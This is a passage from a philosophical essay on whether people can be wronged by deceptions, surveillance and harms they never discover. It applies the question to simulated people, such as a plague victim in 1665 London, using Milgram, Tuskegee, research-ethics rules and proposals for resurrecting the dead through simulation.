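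They argue that the wrong lies in using a person as a thing. They reject the idea that a rapist infringes a property right over the body, because property exists to be used, and a rapist could then claim that he was making better use of the body than its unconscious owner. A person's body is part of her. By treating it as an object available to him, the rapist denies that she is a person.

Freedman (2021), in *Rethinking the Wrong of Rape*, objects that the case isn't harmless. She argues that Gardner and Shute recognize only two kinds of harm: injuries a doctor could detect, and feelings that depend on the victim's own judgement of what happened. She draws on trauma research to identify a third. The brain detects threats without our being aware of them, and extreme stress can alter its circuits, leaving someone with disturbed sleep or panic that she can't explain. In the studies Freedman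 cites, threatening images activated people's amygdalas even when they denied having seen anything. She thinks the wrong of rape consists in this third kind of harm.

Neuroscientists would have to say how much of this could happen to someone who is completely unconscious. But even if they established that a drug prevented any such change in the brain, it is hard to believe that raping a woman who had taken it would be acceptable. Freedman quotes Gardner's reply to another critic of the essay, in *Reasonable Reactions to the Wrongness of Rape* (Gardner, 2017), where he still holds that a rape that causes no trauma is very seriously wrong. She notes that he had by then moved away from the idea of sheer use. Her objection is still a useful warning that an act can affect people who never find out about it.

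### Four theories of the undiscovered wrong

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for us and only pain is bad, so they accept the experience requirement and deny that the nap does any harm. If they are also utilitarians, they judge the stranger by the total happiness that results, including his own enjoyment of the nap. They can still criticize him for taking a risk, since real trespassers do get caught, and they can defend a general rule against trespass because people would worry if they knew that strangers were allowed in. But these criticisms are about other people's peace of mind and have little to do with the owner of the bed. When the case is rape, many people think this is a good reason to reject utilitarianism. A hedonist doesn't have to be a utilitarian, though, and can consistently believe that people have rights which others can violate painlessly.

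Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows it. On this view, the betrayed man was worse off because he wanted loyal friends and didn't have them. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, wanting him to recover and never hearing of him again. If the stranger later recovers, though, it seems absurd to say that Parfit's life has improved. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life, which would include the betrayed man's wish for loyal friends.

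But the desire theory doesn't show that anyone wronged him. A new baker can frustrate a rival's strongest wishes without wronging him. To show that the harm was also a wrong, a desire theorist has to add that the man's friends owed him loyalty, and that duty would explain most of the wrong even if he hadn't been harmed.

Kantians start from what people owe each other as beings who can make their own decisions. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is doing to her, because she doesn't know what it is. As Christine Korsgaard has pointed out, a deceiver depends on the victim's ignorance, since a victim who knew about the deception could decide for herself whether to go along. On this view, the simulator can't use Margery's ignorance as an excuse, because it is how he keeps her from having any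 say.

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, whether an act is wrong depends on what we could justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Anyone with a bedroom has a reason to reject a principle that lets people sleep in others' beds as long as they leave no trace, because she wants to decide who comes in. The trespasser's reason for wanting the principle is much weaker, as he could have slept at home. Her reason is still the stronger one if she never learns of the nap, because the comparison depends on the reasons a person in her position has and not on what she happens to feel.

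Scanlon's test gives different results for different simulators. Margery could reasonably reject a principle that allowed researchers to hide a cure from a dying woman because her ignorance was useful to them. It is less obvious that she could reject one that allowed the makers of a peaceful world to keep quiet about the simulation. The test also compares people's reasons one at a time, so the historians can't add up the small pleasures of a million readers and weigh the total against her five days of fever. They would have a stronger case if someone outside the simulation were going to die without the results.

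### What Margery feels and what she doesn't

Most of what is bad about Margery's August is unrelated to undiscovered wrongs. Her fever would hurt just as much if she had known since childhood that her world was simulated. Even hedonists, who are the least willing to recognize unfelt evils, accept that her pain is bad.

Removing the pain from a simulation makes it easier to see what other wrong remains. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) reports the view that any simulation of the past would be a crime, because it would contain suffering people. It also raises the possibility that a simulated person whose pain passes a certain threshold could temporarily become a philosophical zombie, and afterwards have false memories of having been in pain. If the historians did this for Margery, she would still scream on the fourth day, but she would not consciously feel anything.

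The historians would then have avoided the worst thing they do to her, but she would still feel fear while she is conscious and grief for her children. They would also still be deceiving her, watching her and using her life for their research. She doesn't feel deceived, watched or used, so the experience requirement matters to whether these acts wrong her.

The experience requirement still allows that something can harm you without your knowing about it, as long as it affects your experience. A man whose partner is secretly stealing from their firm may never learn why he is poor, but he is still cold in winter because he can't afford coal. Similarly, Margery's false belief that there is no cure contributes to her anxious search for a sin, which a hedonist can count as a harm caused partly by the deception. But he has no objection to deceptions that don't affect her experience, such as the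 one about the bones in the churchyard.

A desire theorist would go further. Margery has no desire to avoid being simulated, because the idea has never occurred to her. But she is proud of having nursed her mother through a last illness in Kent, which never happened, even in her simulated world. If it matters to her that she really did it, then on this view her life has gone worse in that respect, though she will never know it.

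For Kantians and contractualists, the complaint about deception doesn't depend on any of this. Emma's makers deceive her, make her suffer and watch her. Bradley and Saad also treat these as separate wrongs and ask the makers to justify each one. They assume that an act can wrong someone without harming them, as when someone takes an undue risk with another person's life and no harm results.

Being used is the hardest to assess of the possible wrongs that a victim never feels. Gardner and Shute's victim is nothing but an object to the man who rapes her. Margery runs a household, quarrels with her husband and makes her own choices, so the historians aren't merely using her. But they arranged the plague to study people who have it, and at her bedside they are interested in what they can learn from her illness. A doctor who learns from a dying patient is also trying to help her. If the historians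 were also trying to help Margery, it would be much easier to say that they were treating her as a person.

A person's unawareness at the time neither creates a wrong nor removes one. Ruth, the historian who agreed to spend five days as a plague victim, is as unaware as Margery while she is inside the simulation, but her position is more like that of someone who has lent a friend her key and forgotten about it. If her consent was valid, the operators do only what she authorized.

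### How Margery differs from the betrayed man

Nagel's betrayed man could find out, but Margery can't, because a director like Bostrom's could erase any clue she noticed. A simulator might say that such a secret is too remote from her life to matter.

Kirkpatrick discusses a case from Carl Öhman that tests whether a person can be wronged without ever finding out. Someone uses a woman's public photographs to make a fake pornographic video, with technology that guarantees that neither she nor anybody else can ever learn of it. Kirkpatrick thinks she is wronged, because only she can authorize the use of her likeness. He admits that some readers won't share this intuition and that he can't argue them out of their view. Story and Jenkins, whom he also discusses, think it isn't obvious that a person who keeps such a video to himself does anything inherently wrong.

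A wrong is no less serious because nobody can discover it. The rape in Gardner and Shute's example is just as undiscoverable, and hardly anyone hesitates to call it wrong. People hesitate about the video because it resembles a private fantasy, which most of us think is permissible. So being unable to find out doesn't weaken Margery's complaint. It does remove the utilitarian objection about the risk of discovery, but it also makes her practical position worse, because she can't ask for an apology. And although she can't discover the wrong herself, the simulators could tell her about it at any time.

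Another difference is that the betrayed man may have had loyal friends once, whereas Margery has never lived without the deception. Nagel's example of the brain injury seems to count against her. We don't pity infants as we pity the adult whose injury has left him like one, because infants haven't lost anything. If Margery's misfortune had to be a loss, it would be hard to say what she had lost. She would also face the non-identity problem if she claimed that she could have had a truthful life from the start.

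This weakens the complaint that the simulators took something away from her, but not the other complaints. If the betrayed man's friends had despised him since the day they met, he would never have had a real friendship to lose, but we wouldn't think better of them. Nagel also compares the injured adult with the person he could be now, as well as with the person he was. Margery could learn the truth by this evening if someone told her, while an infant wouldn't understand it.

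The betrayed man is also alone in his mistake, while everybody in Margery's London shares hers. Nagel says that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and that it wouldn't be one for a man if human beings were naturally blind. Perhaps ignorance of the simulators is likewise the natural condition of people in Margery's world. Sharing the mistake with everyone she knows also spares her most of the humiliation that Truman and the betrayed man have reason to feel.

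But Nagel himself doubts that what is normal settles the matter. He asks whether, if we were all bound to die after six months of physical agony, this would be any less unpleasant for being inevitable. The comparison with moles is also flawed because nobody blinded them. If a water company hides from a whole town that its supply contains lead, each resident has the same complaint as if it had deceived only her, and the company can't defend itself by pointing out that the neighbours didn't know either. A shared false belief is innocent when nobody is responsible for it, as with the ancient belief that the sun went round the earth, but the simulators are responsible for their subjects' false belief and don't share it.

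### Watched without knowing it

Watching Margery is separate from deceiving her, so the simulators need a separate justification for it. They could deceive her but never look at the simulation once it was running. They could also watch her without deceiving her, if they announced on the first day that they would record everything.

In 1971 the philosopher Stanley Benn argued that spying on someone is objectionable even if it does no damage, because it deliberately leaves him mistaken about the situation he is acting in. A man may sing, weep or talk to himself when he believes he is alone. If somebody is secretly watching, he isn't doing what he thinks he is doing. Margery tells her husband things she would never tell the parish clerk, and all her life she has decided who may see her naked, frightened or at prayer. The historians watching her have made those decisions useless without her noticing.

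Benn's explanation still involves a mistake on the victim's part. An announcement would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem. A prisoner who knows there is a camera in her cell has no false belief about it, but she has still lost something most of us value. If she never agreed to the camera and can't get away from it, knowing about it doesn't make it acceptable.

In a computer-run simulation, the historians could also read Margery's thoughts, which no human spy could do. Bradley and Saad describe this kind of surveillance in the case of Emma, whose makers monitor her mind as well as her behaviour, usually without her knowledge, to see how she thinks when she believes she is unobserved. They compare her to the citizens of a totalitarian state with very advanced technology. They also anticipate the reply that Emma would agree to this monitoring if asked. She might,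 if her makers had shaped her mind to agree, but Bradley and Saad object to relying on consent that the makers have produced by deceiving and brainwashing her.

A simulator of 1665 could reply that Margery has believed since childhood that someone sees everything she does and knows all her thoughts, and that this comforts her, so a few historians should make no difference. But she presumably accepts God's attention because she believes that he made her, loves her and has a right to judge her. The historians did make her, or at least her world, but they don't love her, and she has never thought that scholars were entitled to listen to her prayers. She also objects to other people's attention. She closes the shutters before undressing, and although she is thinking only of the neighbours, it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't mind strangers watching.

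Some kinds of observation are easier to defend than others. Anyone in Cheapside can see who is walking along it, so a historian who counts passers-by there learns nothing private about them. The machine has to compute Margery's thoughts to run her mind, but no one has to read them. Her simulators could record how many people die in each parish without watching anyone in their bedroom. Anyone who wanted to watch a plague victim's last five days would then have to find someone else like Ruth.

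## Research subjects who were deceived

Historical research is one of the most likely reasons for running a simulation like Margery's. In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006) argued that a future society will very likely be able to create large numbers of completely realistic simulations, will want to, and will overcome any ethical and legal obstacles. In *Comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?* (2006), a note to an email list for humanities scholars, he listed their uses as nostalgia, historical research, testing new forms of artificial intelligence, and backing up civilization in dangerous times.

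The keywords of Jenkins's paper include "ethics of clinical research", and the comparison is a good one because researchers have long deceived human subjects. Clarke's *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* (1999) cites a survey of over 1,000 articles published in four leading social psychology journals between 1959 and 1979. Of the studies, 58 percent involved some form of deception.

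Psychologists usually give the same reason for deception as the historians: people who know about an experiment behave differently. In one kind of study Clarke describes, an actor fakes a heart attack in public so that a researcher can see who helps. A woman who runs over to loosen his collar is in something like Margery's position, since she doesn't know anyone is studying her. But her mistake lasts ten minutes and does her little harm. Stanley Milgram's subjects suffered much more, and some of the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study died.

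### Milgram's shock machine

In 1961 Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began recruiting men for what he told them was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and Milgram's accomplice the "learner". The teacher watched an assistant strap the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher then tested the learner on pairs of words and punished each wrong answer with what he believed was an electric shock, moving up through thirty switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to continue, and eventually told him he had no other choice.

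In the version Milgram published in 1963, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. Twenty-six of the 40 teachers, or 65 percent, went on to 450 volts. Many of them sweated, trembled and stuttered.

The following year, the psychologist Diana Baumrind argued that Milgram had exploited the trust people bring to a laboratory, and she doubted that a friendly talk at the end could undo the damage. A subject might leave with less faith in authority and a lower opinion of himself. According to *Ethics, Deception, and ‘Those Milgram Experiments’* (Herrera, 2001), she called this "inflicted insight". A man who had volunteered to help with research on memory went home knowing that he would torture a stranger if a scientist told him to.

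Simulators would not necessarily avoid this problem by never revealing themselves. Schrag points out in his *Commentary on "Do the Ends Justify the Means?"* that taking part in an experiment can force such self-knowledge on people even if nobody explains the experiment to them afterwards. In a simulated plague, a man who ran away from his sick wife would learn something about himself even if he never found out about the simulation.

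Milgram replied that he hadn't expected so much distress. The psychiatrists he had asked to predict the results thought only about one person in a thousand would continue to the highest shock. Gualeni allows a similar excuse to the makers of the first simulation with conscious people in it, but neither excuse holds once the harm is known. Milgram went on to test about 780 people in more than twenty versions of the experiment, and by then he knew what it did to them.

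Milgram also sent his subjects a questionnaire, and about nine in ten returned it. Wilson (2014), in *Counterfactual Consent and the Use of Deception in Research*, quotes the result Milgram liked to stress, that 83.7 percent said they were glad to have taken part. Most of the others were neutral, and just over 1 percent were sorry.

Gina Perry, a psychologist who went through Milgram's papers and recordings for her 2013 book *Behind the Shock Machine*, found that most of his subjects left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake. They met the learner, who was friendly and bore no grudge, and were told that the shocks had been less severe than they seemed. Many learned the truth only from a report Milgram posted months later, and some may never have learned it. Until then they believed they had hurt a man, though not killed him. The questionnaire asked how they felt now that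 they had read the report, which explained why the research was valuable.

### Whether approval afterwards can stand in for consent

Even if the survey had been faultless and 84 percent of the subjects were sincerely and permanently glad to have taken part, it would still be hard to say that they had consented. If a friend takes your car without asking and returns it with a full tank, you may be delighted and forgive him, and that can end your complaint. But he took the car before you forgave him, and if you had needed to drive to a hospital that morning, your forgiveness would have come too late to help you. The 84 percent also could not forgive Milgram on behalf of the 1 percent who were sorry.

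Clarke considers a proposal that its supporters call "after the fact consent". Researchers would explain the deception after the experiment and use a subject's results only if she agreed. He thinks this might give an angry subject some satisfaction, but that the researchers have already overridden her choice if she would have refused to take part. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) likewise says that consent must be "prospectively obtained".

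Wilson uses surveys like Milgram's as evidence of what people would have said if they had known the truth beforehand. He warns that people who have just been deceived may not be candid. Another difficulty is that people can be glad they did something they would not have agreed to, as many are glad that their parents made them learn to swim.

Simulators would find it harder to survey their subjects afterward. Milgram could write to nearly all of his because they were still alive. If historians simulated the plague of 1665 and revealed themselves at the end of the year, they could give a questionnaire only to the survivors, and the dead may have numbered 100,000 in London alone. The historians could also edit the survivors' minds until they gave more favorable answers, so the survey would be worth very little unless somebody else had controlled the simulation.

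### Treatment that doctors withheld

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began studying untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It enrolled about 600 men, most of them poor farm workers, of whom 399 had syphilis and 201 didn't. The doctors told the men they would treat them for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and did not tell the infected men that they had syphilis. The men received free examinations and hot meals, and the doctors offered burial money to get families to allow autopsies. Schrag mentions that the doctors also handed out aspirin to keep the men's cooperation. In one letter, they invited the men to a "special free treatment" that was actually a spinal tap, which was painful and could not make them better.

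In the 1940s penicillin became the standard cure for syphilis. The researchers didn't offer it to the men, and they tried to stop others from treating them, for instance by giving local doctors a list of the men's names. The study continued until a reporter exposed it in 1972. Estimates of how many men had died of syphilis by then range from 28 to about 100. Some of their wives had caught it, and some of their children were born with it.

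The Tuskegee doctors liked to think that they were observing something that would have happened anyway. Someone simulating the London of 1665 could say this with more justification, since plague had no cure then and has none in her simulation. She doesn't have to send anyone a list of people who must not be treated. But she put the plague in and left the cure out, whereas the Tuskegee doctors, contrary to a common belief, did not give the men syphilis.

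The simulator's control over the cure makes Margery's position worse than that of the Tuskegee men. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. A person is vulnerable to you if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from you, and you are free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that she is less vulnerable if other people could supply it. A Tuskegee subject who moved to Chicago might find a doctor who had never heard of the study, and some of the men did get penicillin. Margery can't get a cure anywhere in her world unless the simulator provides it.

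The historians behave better than the doctors in one respect. The men believed that the doctors were looking after them, many of them for decades, while Margery has no such trust in the historians for them to betray. But betrayal can't have been the only wrong at Tuskegee. If the doctors had carried penicillin and watched the men from a distance without ever speaking to them, they would have told fewer lies, but the same men would have died.

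The Tuskegee syphilis study gives little reason to think that a simulator's results would justify deceiving her subjects. Once doctors could cure syphilis, they had little use for a detailed record of its effects on untreated patients. A civilization that can simulate a whole city can presumably also cure plague, so it would have little medical use for a record of a simulated outbreak.

### The present rules

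Tuskegee led to much of the American regulation of research on people. None of it was written for simulated people. The federal rules define a human subject as a "living individual", and a lawyer could argue that Margery isn't one. But the rules are still useful as a considered view of what researchers may do to people without telling them.

Under the American Psychological Association's current ethics code, psychologists may use deception only if they meet these conditions:

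- The study's significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value justifies the deception.
- Effective methods that don't involve deception aren't feasible.
- They don't deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
- They explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and they let people withdraw their data.

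In an older version of the code, which Clarke quotes, the third condition instead prohibited deception about any "significant aspects" that would affect people's willingness to take part, such as risks, discomfort or unpleasant emotional experiences. Clarke complained that "significant" was vague enough for psychologists to ignore. *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* notes another weakness in the condition, since people consider more than a study's risks when deciding whether to join. For example, a pacifist might refuse to help with harmless research for an army.

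The federal rules apply to research that the government funds or regulates. A committee called an institutional review board normally has to approve such research before it begins. The board can waive consent, or let researchers leave something out of what they tell people, on five conditions, the last four of which appear in Emory University's *Waiver of Consent*:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
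- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If it uses information that identifies people, researchers could not practicably do it with anonymous information.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will get additional pertinent information afterwards.

A risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) explains to its researchers that the second condition is met only if the research itself would be impossible to carry out in practice without the waiver, not merely if asking for consent would be impractical.

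The rules also exempt studies that use what they call benign behavioural interventions, such as having subjects play an online game, from most of their requirements. These interventions must involve adults and be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have lasting ill effects, and the researcher must have no reason to think people will find them offensive or embarrassing. A study that deceives subjects about its nature or purposes can still be exempt, but only if each subject has agreed in advance to take part after hearing that she will be unaware of these things or misled about them.

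### Agreeing without knowing everything

Several philosophers have looked for a kind of agreement that is compatible with deception. Clarke begins with a woman who buys an unfamiliar snack. She doesn't know what is in it, or wouldn't understand the label, but she trusts the food regulator and reasonably decides that it is safe. He then imagines that he is thinking of joining a deceptive experiment, and that the researcher tells everything to Aunt Mabel, a trusted relative who knows him well. She considers how he would react, advises him to go ahead, and keeps the secret. If he agrees because of her advice, he has given what Clarke calls indirect consent.

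This could work well for Ruth, the historian who agreed to be a plague victim for five days. A sister who knew how Ruth had coped with earlier illnesses could watch a recording of the fever and tell her whether to sign. Nobody could have done this for Margery before she existed. Once Margery is grown up, the simulators could confide in one of her aunts and let the aunt advise her, but an aunt who cared about her would tell her to leave London before the end of June.

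Not everyone has an Aunt Mabel to advise them, so Clarke suggests that ethics committees could do so instead. They would give people reliable advice and leave the decision to them. He acknowledges that a committee can't know each person as an aunt would. An unaware participant also can't decide for herself unless she knows there is a decision to make.

A person gives what Wilson calls counterfactual consent if she actually consents and isn't ignorant of any fact that would have made her refuse. Suppose a colleague asks to put your photograph on "the website", and you say yes, thinking he means the department's. If he meant a different one, you have given counterfactual consent only if you would have agreed to that one too.

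Some subjects never consent to anything, such as people who come across a staged emergency, so Wilson uses the second half of the test to sort deceptions. A deception is "counterfactual-defeating" if the hidden information would have made the person refuse, and "counterfactual-compatible" if it wouldn't. He is much more suspicious of the first kind, but he doesn't claim that the second kind makes a study acceptable, because the study may still be too dangerous or lack real consent. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* has a stricter version of the test, under which deception is generally unacceptable if the board thinks the person *may* have declined had she known the true purpose.

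This test is helpful for a simulated life because it can be applied to each secret separately. Margery might not mind the secret about her table, but she would certainly mind the one about the cure, and one such secret is enough to make the deception counterfactual-defeating. The makers of a peaceful and pleasant world might have no such secret, which would give them a good answer to the charge of deception, although they would still have created people without asking them.

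It is harder to find out what Margery would have said. Wilson suggests describing a planned experiment to many people and asking whether they would take part. Clarke objects that some subjects will be unlike the people surveyed, and researchers won't know which ones. The objection is stronger for simulations. A thousand modern volunteers might say they could put up with the 17th century for the sake of knowledge, but few of them expect to meet God when they die, as many people did then.

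Herrera defends a third approach, usually called authorized deception. Psychologists would tell subjects that they were withholding or misrepresenting some details, and subjects would agree to take part on that basis. He compares this to accepting an anaesthetic, where a person also gives up some control for a purpose of their own. Schrag thinks this fails because agreeing to a wrong doesn't make it acceptable. If someone agreed to be your slave and you enslaved him, you would still have wronged him. Herrera finds such objections oddly paternalistic.

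Both seem to be right about different cases. A woman who tells her friends she would like a surprise party has no complaint when they lie to her about Saturday, but she has agreed only to a certain kind of lie about one evening. Ruth can similarly authorize a deception that lasts five days and that someone interrupts each night. Slavery is wrong even with consent, partly because it covers everything and has no end, and a whole simulated life is more like slavery in this respect.

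Inhabitants might authorize a deception as adults. When each of them turned twenty-one, the simulators could announce that researchers were concealing something important about the world and ask whether to continue. Some people would say yes. Most would ask questions first, and Londoners in 1665 would want to know whether they were talking to an angel or a devil. Margery says "Thy will be done" every night and believes that God has reasons he doesn't share with her, but her prayer is addressed to God and doesn't give the simulators permission to deceive her.

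### Reviewing a proposal to simulate a famine

Blight ruined much of the Irish potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. About a million people died over the next few years, from hunger and the fevers that came with it, and the government didn't open soup kitchens across the country until the spring of 1847. Suppose a group of historians and famine-relief experts wants to know how many lives the government would have saved by opening them six months earlier. They propose to simulate a poor district in the west of Ireland twice, once with early soup kitchens and once as it happened. Each run would contain 20,000 conscious inhabitants, all computer-run and unaware that they are simulated. The researchers expect about 4,000 of them to die in the second run.

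This is a much better project than the plague year. The results could help people in real famines, and half the subjects would eat sooner than they would have in history. A board could reasonably accept that it has significant value, although, as Herrera points out, nobody can be sure what an experiment will be worth until it is over.

The board would next ask whether the researchers could manage without the deception. If the inhabitants knew about the study, they would stop behaving like people in 1846, so the applicants can show that asking for consent would ruin it. They would have more trouble showing that they need conscious people, since an ordinary computer model could probably count deaths and bowls of soup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* raises the hope that such models may one day answer some medical questions without the ethical problems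 of testing on people. Putting conscious people inside the model would bring those problems back.

Milgram's critics can point to a version of his experiment that didn't deceive its subjects. For *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, psychologists had people give shocks to a learner they knew was a computer-generated character. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* mentions a critic who thought the experience could still be traumatic.

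The applicants might reply that a starving family's decision to walk five miles for soup depends on shame, exhaustion and fear of catching fever, so only people who feel these things would behave realistically. They may be right, in which case the board should also worry about using figures meant to feel nothing, since any that acted exactly like frightened people might really be frightened.

The board would find that the risk is far above minimal, so the federal rules would not let it waive consent. Many universities have the same limit in their own policies. The University of Nevada, Reno's *342. Informed Consent and Incomplete Disclosure or Deception*, for example, rules out deception in any study above minimal risk. The applicants argue that their study's risk is minimal because the rules compare a study's risks with those of daily life, and starvation is part of daily life in this district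 in 1847. Many bioethicists already reject this reading for people who live in dangerous places, because it would allow researchers to do worse things to those who are worst off. The argument is even less persuasive from applicants who design the daily life themselves.

The psychologists' code leads to the same result more directly. The researchers expect the study to cause severe pain and distress, so they may not deceive people about it, however valuable it is. The board could reject the study on this ground alone, without weighing the subjects' suffering against the benefits to future famine victims.

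If it carried on, it would find that the applicants can meet the condition about anonymous information by publishing totals for each parish without names, but not the condition about rights and welfare, because an inhabitant who knew the truth could demand food, and the waiver removes that possibility. The exemption for benign interventions doesn't apply either, since it covers only adults who have agreed in advance to something brief and painless.

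The board might also ask how the researchers would respond to a subject who objected. *We are the Earthworms! Aliens Using 3R on Humans* reports on interviews with animal researchers about an imaginary case in which aliens experiment on humans without asking them. One said that even if you can't ask an animal to take part, you can look for signs of assent or dissent. Such signs would be easy to find in the simulated Ireland, where people would eat grass, sell their furniture to pay for a passage to America, and break into grain stores. If the researchers running the simulation treated this as dissent and a reason to stop, they would have to end it in the first winter.

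Someone outside the research team would need the power to make the researchers stop. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a person, but only if a man called Balthasar gets a device that can alter her mind or kill her at any time. Chomanski thinks accepting the offer would be fine in a world where everyone always acts justly, and plainly wrong in a world of sadists. In our world, he thinks it depends on what institutions would do to restrain Balthasar, and he points out that the people who run them are no more saintly than anyone else. A board that approved the famine and then relied on the applicants' own reports would be giving the applicants the same power over the simulated people that Balthasar has over the embryo's future self. The board would at least need its own access to the machine and the ability to add food to the simulation.

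Finally, the board would ask about debriefing, which Schrag divides into revealing the deception and trying to remove its bad effects. The researchers could reveal the deception to the survivors, but Schrag warns that debriefing can add to the harm. It would here, because a man who had buried three children would learn that the blight was a setting in a program and that his neighbours in the other run had got soup in October.

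Nora dies in February 1847. The applicants might argue that they have to give subjects information afterwards only "whenever appropriate", and that it can't be appropriate for the dead. That would be sensible in ordinary research, where a death is usually an accident. But in this study the researchers are counting deaths, so they would be planning never to explain themselves to the people they had treated worst.

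Under the psychologists' code, the researchers must explain the deception as early as is feasible, which for Nora means before she dies. Someone could appear at her bedside and tell her everything. She would ask for food, for her children first. If the researchers gave it to her, they would lose a data point. If they refused, telling her the truth would only have made her last hours worse.

The researchers could instead tell Nora's husband. When President Clinton apologized for the Tuskegee study in 1997, only eight of the men were still alive, and the apology to the rest had to go to their families. Nora's husband deserves an explanation anyway, since the researchers deceived and starved him too. But he can't receive Nora's explanation on her behalf, just as he couldn't have consented for her.

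Unlike the Public Health Service, the researchers could save the state of Nora's mind at the moment of death, restart it in a healthy body, and tell her what they had done. If the woman who woke up was Nora, they could apologize and offer her a long, comfortable life with her children, and they would certainly owe her that. It wouldn't have made the winter any less painful, and it would be hard to explain to her why they had waited until she was dead if they could always have fed her. She would also have the right to withdraw her data, and they would have to remove her death from their results if she asked.

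## Re-creating the dead together with their deaths

The famine researchers might restart Nora's mind because they owed her something for starving her. A few writers want restarting people to be the whole purpose of simulating the past. They hope a future civilization will simulate history to bring back everyone who died in it. They accept that these people would first have to relive their lives, including most of the pain.

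One forerunner is the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought that a superintelligence could use the energy of the universe's final collapse to reconstruct all possible people. Jacob Cannell's *Resurrection through simulation*, a 2012 essay on the forum LessWrong, proposed a method that doesn't need the universe to end. Alexey Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* set out a step-by-step procedure and tried to answer the ethical objections.

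Take a 23-year-old British private called Albert Rudge. On a July night in 1917, German guns shell his trench near Ypres with mustard gas, a new weapon. He feels little at first. By morning he is vomiting and can't open his eyes, and over the next few days his skin blisters and he struggles to breathe. He dies on the ninth day in a hospital on the French coast. His wife Ada keeps his thirty-one letters, the last dictated to a nurse. Centuries later the letters belong to Helen, a descendant who would like to meet him.

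### Why they would run his life again

In Turchin's procedure, an AI first collects surviving traces of the past, such as letters, photographs and DNA from graves. It then simulates human history, steering it towards known results, so that Homer writes the *Iliad* and Albert writes his letters. When a simulated person dies, the AI records the state of his mind. When the simulated history ends, the AI puts these minds into a second simulation, an afterlife that may at first look like the one each person's religion led him to expect. Albert was a Methodist, so he would wake up in something like a Methodist heaven, and his hosts would gradually explain where he really was.

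Turchin considers some shortcuts. The AI could adjust a general model of a human mind until it behaved like Albert, but he thinks the result would be rough, like a very advanced chatbot. The AI could also learn to continue Albert's writings, but that would take far more than thirty-one letters. When so much is missing, he thinks it makes more sense to start with Albert's DNA and the conditions he grew up in, then simulate his life to re-create him.

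Simulating one person's life means simulating parts of the hundreds or thousands of other people in it, so Turchin thinks it is more efficient to simulate everyone at once. Evidence about one person also helps reconstruct the others. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it.

Re-creating a person accurately means re-creating his pain. The man who wrote the later letters had spent two winters in the trenches, and someone who had spent them in comfort would have written different ones. In the discussion under Cannell's essay, one commenter hopes the simulators could avoid bringing back traumatized people. The reply is that repairs have to wait until after death, because people's histories are so interconnected that large changes would produce largely different people. Turchin likewise says that anyone who wants an exact immortal copy of himself must go through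 all the suffering of his life again, though he admits that not everybody will like this.

Another commenter argues that the re-run would add no suffering to the world, because Albert's pain has already happened and an exact copy of an experience doesn't count as more of it. Few people would accept this argument from a torturer who repeated yesterday's session on a new copy of the victim. It wouldn't justify simulating Albert anyway, because the simulators have to guess most of what he felt, so their copy isn't exact and would include new pain wherever they guessed wrong.

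### Whose permission would count

Albert never agreed to this, but some people living now could. Turchin recommends collecting data about oneself, for instance by constantly recording video and taking psychological tests, so that a future AI has more to reconstruct the person from. Someone who does this and asks to be re-created has given something like advance consent. But he can consent only for himself, and re-running his life would also bring back his mother, his schoolfriends and the man who sold him bread.

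The simulators could presume Albert's consent. In chapel he used to say that he believed in the resurrection of the body, so he presumably hoped to live again. But he expected God to resurrect him without making him live through the war again. Turchin accepts that most people don't expect immortality to mean reliving their lives and then appearing in a completely different world. Suppose Albert also once wrote to Ada that he wouldn't go through June again for a hundred pounds. He wasn't considering an offer of eternal life, so the remark doesn't settle whether he would have consented, but it is better evidence than any the simulators have that he would.

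Turchin would allow some people to refuse, and an unconscious figure could take the place of anyone who didn't want to be simulated. But he also argues that refusing only raises the relative chance that a hostile AI will revive the person, so the simulators probably shouldn't take a refusal literally, and by that reasoning they could overrule anyone. For people who killed themselves, he suggests that most of their problems could be solved, and that in extreme cases the AI could split the person in two and switch off the part that wants to die. If a man in Albert's company had shot himself in 1916, the simulators would be making a drastic change to his mind to return him to a life he had tried to leave.

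Helen might offer to decide for Albert. Relatives already make some choices for the dead, such as how to bury them and whether to publish their letters. In 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI avatar of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead, forgive his killer in words his sister had written. His sister may well have been right about what he would have said. But Helen never met Albert, she wants him back partly for her own sake, and she won't be the one suffering in the hospital. If she instead acted as his guardian, as a parent does for a sick child, she would have to choose what was best for him. She might decide to give him a new life, but she would have to look for a way to do it without the gas.

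The re-created Albert can speak for himself, but he has already died once in the simulation by the time his hosts tell him the truth. His consent matters for what happens next, so they should ask him whether he wants to go on living and to meet Helen. Even if he says the nine days were worth it, he can't give them permission afterwards any more than Milgram's subjects could. They will also have been upgrading his mind, as Turchin proposes, to help him adapt to the new world.

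### Copies that feel nothing

People already make chatbots and avatars that imitate particular individuals, living or dead. Those who debate these systems don't assume that the systems are conscious, so the debate is mostly about what the makers owe to the person being imitated.

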